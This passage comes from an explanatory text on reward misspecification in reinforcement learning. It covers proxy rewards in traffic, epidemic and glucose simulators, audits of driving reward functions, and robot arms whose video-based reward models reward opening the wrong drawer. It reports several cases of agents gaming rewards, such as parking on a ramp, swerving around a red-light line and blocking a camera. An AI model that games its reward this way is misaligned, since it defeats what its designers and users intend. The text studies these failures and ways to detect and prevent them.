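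In the clearest example, cars from an on-ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The learner controls the self-driving cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true objective is short commutes with gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaces commuting time with average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge. The highway traffic no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp could not finish their commutes.

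A hypothetical example shows how stopping on the ramp can raise the proxy, average speed. Suppose 20 cars average 27 metres per second when one of them merges. If that car instead stops on the ramp and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted network. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. On the blocked ramp, the three detectors they report scored 53, 55 and 71 percent.

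Other kinds of capability besides network size mattered too. The true reward tended to fall when Pan and colleagues gave learners finer control of the cars or better data on infections. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, much as happened with the delivery robot.

Some of the five failures are less convincing than others because they depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the epidemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many health officials might consider this the better policy, and it counts as a failure only because the true reward also penalises the political damage of acting before the public can see a reason to.

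The glucose case is even more awkward, because Pan and colleagues take the view of a patient who is short of money, treating the expected cost of treatment as the true objective and health risk as the flawed proxy. Larger networks reduced the health risk by giving more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator with health as the true objective and the cost of insulin as the flaw in the proxy. Most people would probably find that version more natural.

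None of these simulators controlled anything real. The researchers built in the flaws on purpose, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often engineers' rewards fail. Many of the learners also didn't exploit the flaws. Of the 23 on-ramp policies that Pan and colleagues could classify clearly, seven were bad.

Still, the blocked ramp is better evidence about real systems than box surfing in hide-and-seek, because it doesn't depend on a bug. Stopping one car to speed up the others would work on a real highway. People would also complain within minutes, so a company would probably notice it in the first road trial.

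Simulations like this one are a stronger warning when the neglected harm takes months to appear or falls on people the company doesn't measure.

### Why a good proxy stops being good

Pan and colleagues found that the true reward could fall even when it had a strong positive correlation with the proxy, so these failures cannot all be blamed on proxies that had little to do with the true objective. The on-ramp was the exception, with a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues, working with the same traffic simulator, found a positive correlation.

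The two results are compatible because the correlation depends on whose driving is measured. Pan and colleagues measured it on their own learners' behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues on a model of ordinary human driving. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but not once a car can park on the ramp indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition on this observation. They start from a *base policy*, a trusted way of behaving such as human driving. A reward function is a *correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a reward that is the opposite of what the designers want isn't a proxy, and a policy that beats the base policy but falls short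 of the ideal isn't gaming the reward.

This is less demanding than the definition by Skalse and colleagues, and so it leaves room for positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for example, includes a proof that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in this weaker sense. Laidlaw and colleagues' own guarantee applies to any policy that avoids states and actions the base policy never visits:

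true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It grows quickly if the new policy often visits states and actions that the base policy rarely visits.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the formula gives a lower bound of −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same gain on the proxy therefore guarantees a gain in true reward only when the policy stays close to familiar behaviour.

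### Staying close to a trusted policy

The formula leads to a training method that rewards the proxy and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs compares the actions the two policies choose. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it should also compare the states the policies reach. In the glucose simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy takes almost the same actions, but over many doses the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

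Their experiments support this. In the glucose simulator, the base policy scored −72.6 thousand on the true reward. Training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to −599 thousand. Adding a penalty on actions alone did no better than the base policy, while a penalty on both states and actions raised the score to −47.6 thousand. Training directly on the true reward, which is possible only in a simulator, reached −43.4 thousand. In the traffic simulator, the penalty on states and actions achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement over the base policy. In the epidemic simulator, even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth, perhaps because it kept the new policy close to a poor base policy.

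These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by checking results against the true reward, which real designers don't have. They also found that the trained policies still visited some states the base policy never reached. The method uses a second neural network to recognise unfamiliar states, and that network had too little training. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

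Liu and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, which trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their tests, this gave better worst-case scores than the earlier method and similar scores on the true reward. A variant that assumes the designers know every feature that matters did well when that was true, but worse when the true reward included features missing from training, which is another case of omitted attributes.

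The approach also needs a value for the correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case score. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. All their tests were in simulators or on language models.

Outside a simulator, developers first need a trustworthy policy for the new one to stay close to. Competent human drivers provide one for driving, and the older rule-based controller provides one for a cooling plant. A recommender could stay close to its current version, but this would guarantee only that the new feed is no worse than the old one. If the old feed already serves its users badly, staying close to it would preserve that problem.

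In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) object that staying close to a trusted policy can also block real improvements, and they propose a method that does not use one. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the system predicts how its policy would change with and without learning from that experience. It scores both predictions by its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

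The method needs some initial data free of gaming, which the system uses to form its first estimate of value. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected these data in versions with the loophole removed, which is possible only if the designers already know about the loophole. For the simulated robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the false rewards the researchers had planted. Clean data would be harder to find for a recommender whose logs come from years of optimising for clicks.

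## How sound are the reward functions written for self-driving cars?

Pan and colleagues deliberately planted the flaws in their traffic simulator. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for unintended flaws in the reward functions of 19 publications on RL for driving, ten of which they examined closely. Only one of the ten described its learning problem completely, so they wrote to the researchers behind the other nine for the missing details.

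These reward functions come from research, not from the cars that companies run on public roads, so a flaw in one of them is not evidence of a flaw in those cars.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions. The most informative involve looking for shaping rewards, comparing pairs of drives, and calculating how many crashes a reward function allows. None of these requires training a policy.

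### Rewarding a way of driving

A driving reward should measure outcomes, such as arriving or colliding, and leave the learner to work out how to drive. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications also used shaping rewards, which guide the learner towards a particular way of driving, and two more arguably did. Cars earned points for keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight, and lost points for changing lanes or, in one paper, for having the turn signal on.

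Most of these are usually good habits, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues accept some trade-offs between reward terms. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages the hard acceleration that might avoid a collision, but people care about both fuel and collisions, so with the right weights the trade-off can leave them better off. Nobody cares about lane position for its own sake, so a car that gives up safety or time to stay centred makes things worse.

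Reward shaping can be harmless if designers use a method that guarantees it, such as potential-based shaping. Eight of the ten closely examined papers used shaping, and none of them offered such a guarantee or separated the shaping from the true reward. One reported that its cars, in a racing game, failed to take the best line round the track, partly because the shaping rewarded them more for staying in the middle.

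### Crash or park

The next check compares two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. One car stays parked. The other drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could estimate both scores for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. (One of the seven was for the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

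The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is an extreme case. It gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. Knox and colleagues estimate that, on a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 points and a parked car scores 0.

However, a completed trip on the same route scores 1,003. A crash ends the drive, so the car loses about 500 points it could still have earned. A learner that can finish safely will score more by doing so. The check shows that these rewards go wrong when no safe way forward is available, but not that they teach cars to crash.

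A blocked road is one such situation. Another of the seven rewards deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 points for a collision, which ends the drive. A car that waits behind an obstacle until the 50-second time limit loses 50 points, while one that hits it straight away loses about 10. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) also warn, in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, that the penalties for lack of progress can add up to more than the penalty for hitting whatever is in the way.

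Some of the scores depend on guesses. One reward penalises the car for departing from a target speed. Knox and colleagues calculated a score of −3,711 for a parked car by assuming that its target would stay at 60 km/h, but the learner sets the target itself. If it lowered the target almost to zero on an empty road, the parked car would score about 2,300, because the reward also gives points for distance from other vehicles. A completed trip scores only 550. The reward is flawed under both assumptions, but in opposite directions.

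### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward function can score staying parked above crashing and still encourage driving that is far too risky. Knox and colleagues measure this with the *indifference point*, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score.

Suppose a reward pays 1 point per km on a 10 km trip and deducts 20 points for a crash, which happens at 5 km. A completed trip scores 10, a crash scores 5 − 20 = −15, and a parked car scores 0. If the car completes a fraction p of its trips, driving and parking are equally good when

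10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.6, so out of ten trips, six cover 10 km each and four end in a crash after 5 km. In total, the car drives 80 km and crashes four times, or once every 20 km. If it crashes less often than that, it gets more reward by driving than by staying parked.

If a reward function gives 1 point per km, the number of km between crashes at the indifference point equals the crash penalty in points. A designer who wants no more than one crash per million km therefore needs a penalty of about a million points.

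The difference matters when progress and safety conflict. Suppose the same car is halfway through its trip when a broken-down lorry blocks its lane. Overtaking into oncoming traffic earns the remaining 5 points if it works and loses 20 if it ends in a crash. With those numbers, the car should overtake if the chance of a crash is below 20 percent. With a penalty of a million, it should wait unless the chance is below about one in 200,000.

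Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than that. The strictest, from a paper on driving through crowds, had an indifference point of one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenagers' crash rate. The only other reward that passed the crash-or-park test was for crossing intersections, and its indifference point was about one crash in every six attempts.

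The comparison isn't quite fair, because the teenagers' figure covers all their driving, including long stretches of easy road, while these two rewards cover only difficult manoeuvres. But that difference is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000, and a crash in one of every six turns would be unacceptable anyway.

One way to choose a better penalty is to express the whole reward in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If each kilometre were worth a dollar to the passenger, and each dollar counted as one point, a fatal crash would need a penalty of at least 11.6 million points. Progress is also hard to price. A simple payment per kilometre would reward a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second.

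### Why the penalties are small

Small crash penalties let an agent practice driving. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so if each crash subtracts a million points, it scores higher by staying parked. It then learns to stay parked and gets no practice. In the 10 km example, an agent that crashes every 30 km still scores higher by driving if the penalty is 20.

Knox and colleagues reply that this confuses the goal with a teaching aid. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it during training. If driving earns 1 point per km, a learner that crashes every 30 km does better by driving than by parking as long as the penalty is below 30. For one that crashes every 1,000 km, the limit is 1,000. Once the penalty reaches its true value, the earlier, smaller penalties no longer affect which policy is best. They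 did not test this, but list it as future work.

Despite these flaws, Knox and colleagues saw no blatant loopholes in the driving papers, such as the one that led the boat to circle in a lagoon. They think this may be because researchers had tuned the rewards by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process had trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. A team that tuned its reward this way would notice a car driving in circles and change the reward that caused it. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers write flawed driving rewards, but it contains little evidence that learners exploit them.

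### The trouble with trial and error

Tuning of this kind may produce a reward that works only under the conditions it was tuned under. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Three members of the team also worked on the driving survey. Of the 24 RL practitioners surveyed for the 2023 paper, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

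The experiments use a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible. A reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

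Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective. Changing a single setting changed the ranking almost completely. For example, the rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

The researchers also compared 107 rewards across four learning algorithms. One reward led to an average true score of 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and only 107 with A2C. They had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so luck probably exaggerated it. When they repeated the test with 30 more runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, still a ninefold difference.

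The A2C agent had mostly failed to learn from the reward, not found a way to game it. Still, a team that changes its learning algorithm can't assume that a reward it tuned for the old one will work as well with the new one.

In a second study, 30 people with RL training, mostly doctoral students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. In 53 percent of cases, the best policy under the final reward did worse than it should have in at least one arrangement of the food and water. But 83 percent of the rewards were correct when food and water were close together, so a designer who tested only that arrangement would often have missed the fault.

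Booth and colleagues also judged that 15 of 22 participants had overfitted their rewards, meaning they had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition is generous because it requires a much better result with only one algorithm.

The incorrect rewards often had the same cause. Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up over time. One of them chose the reasonable-looking values of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. With these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points at most steps. The reward for the mug robot that paces back and forth has the same fault.

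An hour's work on one toy game can't show how often professional teams make this mistake over months of development. But the game was much simpler than driving, and its rewards had only four numbers to get wrong.

Language models now do some of this trial and error. They write the code for a reward, receive a report on how the trained policy behaved, and revise the code. They seem to have learned to favour the same reward components as researchers. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, a reward for staying near the centre line was among the ten components the model wrote most often.

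*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared 30 ways of improving this automated process on simulated robots and found that only four clearly helped. It also found that a policy could score highly and still behave poorly. Automated revision can't correct this fault if the same score guides it. Of 67 policies trained on a humanoid robot benchmark, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. The only two raters were from the research team, but two simple scripts confirmed the problem by earning comparable rewards while hopping backwards or rocking on the spot.

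### Checking a reward before training

The checks by Knox and colleagues depend on someone thinking of the right drives to compare. Abouelazm and colleagues consider this impractical for a task as complex as driving, and in 2024 they found no framework that validates driving rewards automatically.

Some tools can partly check whether a reward function is sound. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behaviour agrees with a person's, although the measure is only as reliable as the preferences the person reports. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for road scenes that expose a bad reward. One scene that led to a crash was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which a designer might well have thought too easy to be worth testing.

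*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses a stricter method from software engineering, in which a program called a model checker explores every state that a mathematical model of the car and its surroundings can reach. Before any training, the checker can establish whether a safe route exists, given the errors in the car's sensors and how often the car can act, and if there is no safe route, changing the reward function cannot create one.

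The checker can also find every action that keeps the car from colliding or leaving the road, and RL then chooses only among those actions. This restriction, called a safety shield, makes a lenient crash penalty much less dangerous because the learner can no longer choose to crash. But the proof applies to the model, so it holds for real driving only if the model's assumptions about other road users are accurate. The search is also exhaustive, and in Gu's earlier experiments the computing time grew exponentially with the length of the drive.

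Abouelazm and colleagues suggest replacing weighted sums with "rulebooks", which rank rules by priority, so that nobody has to decide how many points a collision is worth. But any movement carries some risk, so a car that strictly ranks avoiding collisions above all else should never move. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which is the same decision that the indifference point makes visible.

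### Driving rewards in 2026

Many of the patterns that Knox and colleagues criticised are still common. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up distance, speed and penalties for leaving the middle of the lane and for crashing. Abouelazm and colleagues had complained that many rewards penalise a scrape as heavily as hitting a pedestrian at speed. *CRAFT* (2026) partly addresses this, because one of its collision penalties grows with the speed of impact. Its other reward deducts 5 points for a collision and 2 for running a red light, so one collision counts the same as running two and a half red lights.

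*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for comfort, speed and lane position instead of adding them, so poor driving shrinks the reward for progress. It scores driving in blocks of 3.2 seconds, and a block that contains a crash scores −5. A car that collects more than 5 points of progress before it crashes still outscores one that stays parked and collects nothing.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) give enough detail in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* to work out the result of the crash-or-park test. They trained policies in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. The car earns 0.25 points per waypoint, which it reaches about every five seconds at the speed limit. At the harshest setting, it loses 1 point for hitting another vehicle, plus 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed, or about 2.4 points in total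 at 50 km/h.

A car that crashes after 20 seconds has earned 1 point from four waypoints and ends with −1.4, while a parked car scores close to zero, so the reward passes the test on a 40-second trip. It fails on a two-minute trip, because a car that crashes after one minute has earned 3 points and ends with 0.6. At 50 km/h the waypoints are worth about 3.6 points per km, so the indifference point is roughly one crash every 0.7 km, slightly more lenient than the strictest reward in the 2021 survey.

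The indifference point of one crash every 0.7 km shows how badly a car could drive before parking became the better option, not how often it will crash. It is a poor guide to how a good learner will drive when safety and progress rarely conflict. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of an earlier system, Gigaflow, whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated km between incidents. A lenient reward can produce a careful driver because a car that crashes also loses the reward for its future waypoints, and a skilled driver can usually avoid crashing without giving up much progress. Gigaflow's cars, however, shared the road with copies of themselves, which are probably easier to predict than people.

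In the Tartu simulator, Sisask and colleagues deliberately varied the crash penalty from car to car, down to zero, so that training would include both cautious and reckless drivers. They tested the policies with the harshest setting.

The researchers' reward also has no penalty for driving through stop signs or give-way signs, because their map doesn't distinguish between the two. In tests, the cars generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. The researchers watched 117 stop-sign violations and judged 14 percent of them dangerous.

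They also found a case of specification gaming. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the intersection, and the car loses points for crossing it. One policy learned to run red lights without a penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to go around the line. It did the same in CARLA, the simulator the researchers used for testing, and this accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 traffic-light violations they inspected. Most of the others came from a difference in how the two simulators define a violation.

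Like the blocked on-ramp, this trick would work on a real street, although a safety driver would presumably notice it at once. Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, even though Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward treats them much as theirs does. They don't know why only their own policy exploited the gap.

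## Do physical robots exploit flawed rewards?

The car that swerved around a red light was simulated, as were most of the robots in the earlier examples. Evidence from physical machines is much scarcer, and some cases that sound physical are not. For example, Opryshko and colleagues modelled one of their false rewards on an overloaded motion sensor in a legged robot, but the robot was simulated.

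A robot claw from 2017 is probably the best-known case. Human judges compared short videos of its attempts to grasp an object, and their choices determined the reward. The claw learned to stop between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object when it wasn't. This claw seems to have been simulated too. But the trick relied on the judges seeing the scene from one angle, not on errors in the simulated physics, so it could also fool people who watch a real claw through a single camera.

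In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a case in which a flawed score was exploited on real hardware, though the hardware was not a robot and the method was not RL. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular electrical signal. The algorithm tried its candidates on a physical circuit board and scored their output. One candidate scored well by acting as a radio, picking up signals from nearby computers and amplifying them. This worked because the score depended on the signal but not on where it came from. The circuit would presumably have been useless in a room without computers, so it resembles an exploit that works only in a simulator.

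Better evidence comes from robot arms that researchers trained in 2026 with a newer kind of reward.

### Scoring a robot from video

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a reward function can compute how far a cup is from a shelf. A real robot has to estimate that distance from its cameras and other sensors. Some goals are hard to measure even in a simulator. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that a program can compute distance from positions but needs other evidence to assess cleanliness.

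*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports that most teams training real robots either pay people to label each attempt or write a reward formula by hand and tune it through long trial and error. Both methods take so much work that they have severely limited the use of RL on real robots.

The alternative is a reward model, a trained model that supplies the reward by scoring behaviour. The simplest kind is a *success classifier*, which returns the probability that a new picture shows the finished task. Engineers train it on pictures of the finished task and pictures of other situations, so they don't have to write down what, for example, a closed drawer looks like.

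Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warned that an RL agent can learn to exploit a classifier used as its reward, just as it can exploit a hand-written reward. The classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, but the robot keeps producing new ones as it trains. If the classifier wrongly labels an awkward pose as success, training will steer the robot towards that pose.

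Their remedy is to retrain the classifier as the robot learns. After each round, they add pictures from the robot's attempts to the training set as examples of failure, so the classifier learns to reject poses that fooled it before. HIL-SERL, a later method for training real robot arms, also adds examples to correct the classifier's errors.

Newer reward models cover many tasks. They are vision-language models, neural networks trained on both images and text. Engineers give the model a video of a robot and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and it returns a score. The RoboReward models by Lee and colleagues rate an attempt from 1 to 5.

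Most recorded robot data show successes, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures. They cut some videos short and paired others with instructions that the robot had not followed. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot attempts, and none did well on every task. A real robot learned better with rewards from RoboReward than with rewards from a Google model built for robotics, but not as well as with rewards from people.

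They also found that more accurate reward models tended to produce more successful policies. On three simulated tasks, a model's accuracy on attempts it hadn't seen had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. *Physical AI* warns that accuracy on existing records doesn't guarantee reliability once training pushes the robot into new situations. Both claims can be true, because a model that is more accurate on average can still contain a serious mistake, and the robot will learn to exploit that mistake if doing so earns more reward.

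### The bowl and the corn

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, observed RoboReward making such a mistake while a real robot arm was learning from it. They had built a rival reward model, Robometer, from more than a million robot and human videos, including many failures. It learned to estimate progress, recognise success and identify the better of two attempts.

The arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. It started with a general-purpose policy that succeeded 20 percent of the time, then practised for about 40 minutes. The reward model scored each attempt and ended it once it classified the task as complete.

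During training, the reward model RoboReward signaled success 51 times, and 45 of those signals were false. It often gave the top score when the robot arm had moved the wrong object. Another reward model, Robometer, signaled success 18 times, none of them false. The arm succeeded in 55 percent of trials after training with RoboReward and 85 percent after training with Robometer.

The second task was to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The starting policy often dropped the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the top score. After training with RoboReward, the arm still succeeded only 20 percent of the time and often dropped the corn into the dish rack. With Robometer, it reached 70 percent.

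This is good evidence that the reward was flawed on real hardware and that the flaw damaged learning, but weaker evidence of exploitation. The arm already dropped corn in the wrong place before training, and the success rates don't show whether training made that mistake more common or just failed to correct it.

The comparison also comes from the team that developed the winning model, and each result is based on 20 test trials. The test may have been unfair to RoboReward, because Lee and colleagues designed it to rate completed attempts, but Liang and colleagues also used it to score attempts in progress and decide when to stop them.

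### The wrong drawer

Robometer had no failures with the bowl, but it did fail with drawers. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, tested what happens when a policy trains against Robometer.

The robot is told to open the closed middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt in the simulator succeeds if the middle drawer opens at least 54 millimetres. It counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the middle drawer opens less than that and the robot pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further. In nearly all the other failures, the robot achieves very little.

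Luo and colleagues further trained a policy that had learned from demonstrations, using 5,040 simulated attempts per run. In five runs, the reward was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the end of each attempt. In five control runs, the reward was actual task completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened.

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. Training on true completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The task, the starting policy and the training method were the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

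The team then ran three policies of each kind on a real Franka arm in front of a full-size replica of the cabinet, with 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success, simulator | Wrong drawer, simulator | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

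On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 10 trials to 29 after training on Robometer, compared with 12 after training on true completion. The difference between the two trained conditions is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in success after Robometer training is less certain because its interval includes zero.

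All three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the completion policies did. In an earlier test with one policy of each kind, the Robometer policy also opened the wrong drawer more often, but 40 trials per policy were too few to be conclusive.

The wrong-drawer behaviour worked on a physical cabinet, so it is not a simulator exploit. When the team used Robometer to score videos of the real arm before its further training, wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials.

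But the arm did no learning itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a robot would find an exploit in the real world. It shows that a robot can carry one over from simulation. It also covers only one laboratory task, in which the policies failed at least four times out of five on the real arm and an open drawer made the mistake easy. Nobody was hurt, and the robot was not in commercial service.

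RoboReward shows the same fault as Robometer. In simulation, training on it raised success by 5.9 points but also raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6. Luo and colleagues also tried the full method that Robometer's developers recommend, which rewards progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. It raised success by 5.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 11.1.

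### Why the usual checks pass

An engineer would normally check a reward model by seeing whether it scores successes higher than failures. Robometer passes this check, scoring the success higher in 85 percent of random success-failure pairs from the starting policy's attempts.

That figure depends on which failures the policy produces. Of its 424 failures in 512 attempts, 352 were the kind where little happens, and successes outscored those 91 percent of the time. Successes outscored the 72 wrong-drawer failures only 54 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

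(352/424) × 91% + (72/424) × 54% ≈ 85%

Success at detecting easy failures therefore hides mistakes on difficult ones. When the instruction was changed to "pick up the cup", Robometer's scores fell almost to zero, so it could tell that the videos showed a different kind of task. But when the instruction was "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. RoboReward made the same mistake, even though its training data included videos paired with the wrong instruction.

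The success rate, the other usual check, rose during training. This is the more worrying part of the result, because the robot got better at the task while getting worse in one particular way. In the simulators of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, exploiting a flawed reward often lowered the true reward, which would alert anyone who measured it.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for an idealised kind of training, which maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The strength of the penalty is β. For a group of attempts with the same score, the best policy under this rule has

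new share ∝ old share × exp(score/β)

Suppose a robot succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 15 percent and achieves little in the other 65 percent. The reward model scores these outcomes 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20, and β is 0.25. The numbers are invented, but the scores are close to those in the experiment.

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/β) | Old share × exp(score/β) | New share |
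|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 0.70 | 16.4 | 3.29 | 49% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 0.65 | 13.5 | 2.02 | 30% |
| Little happens | 65% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 1.45 | 21% |

Successes more than double, and wrong-drawer openings nearly double. The reward model ranks the three outcomes in the correct order, but opening the wrong drawer still becomes more common because it only has to score higher than the attempts it replaces. It scores 0.65, well above the average of about 0.37 before training.

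The real policies changed in this way. In five further training runs from a different starting policy, 302 of the attempts that had achieved little became successes and another 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures.

With harder optimisation, the highest-scoring outcome becomes dominant. If the wrong drawer scored 0.75 and β were 0.02, success would fall from 20 percent to 10, and the robot would open the wrong drawer in the other 90 percent of attempts. Something similar happened in a restricted version of the experiment, where training could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that steer the robot's movements. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

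The formula is only approximate for the main experiment. Luo and colleagues applied it to the starting policy's actual scores and set β to match the rise in reward that training achieved. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2, but over eight runs they rose by an average of 10.0 and 10.2. The predictions differ from the results partly because reweighting can only make existing behaviour more or less common, while training can also produce new behaviour.

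The formula also shows a weakness in the advice to keep a new policy close to a trusted one. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14 percent of attempts, so a new policy could become worse just by making that mistake more often. In the experiment, gentler training slowed the rise in wrong-drawer failures but did not prevent it.

### Predicting the failure

Engineers can apply the formula before training because it uses only the starting policy's attempts and their scores. Luo and colleagues suggest running the policy once, labelling each attempt and scoring it with the reward model. If a bad outcome has a higher average score than the attempts it would replace, training will probably make it more common. The test takes between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person can label the attempts from video.

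In a second simulated test of this, the robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a similar reddish cube lies nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the wrong cube instead of the right one. The important comparison is then between the scores for the two stacks. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one particular position, whether or not it was the right cube.

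The team therefore predicted that training would make the mistake more common when the wrong cube was in the favoured position, but not when the cubes swapped places. In the first set-up, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts. In the second, they fell from 18 percent to zero, and the robot stacked the right cube in 88 percent of attempts. Results from a third set-up, which sometimes used a blue cube as the wrong one, also matched the prediction.

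The test was correct in all nine studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. However, the studies cover only two tasks, and several share a starting policy.

The test also requires someone to name the bad outcome in advance. Luo and colleagues knew to look for the wrong drawer because Liang and colleagues had already seen RoboReward reward the wrong object. A team that labelled attempts only as successes or failures would have missed it. Watching the highest-scoring videos might reveal some bad outcomes no one had predicted, but only if the starting policy already produces them.

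### Putting the other drawers back

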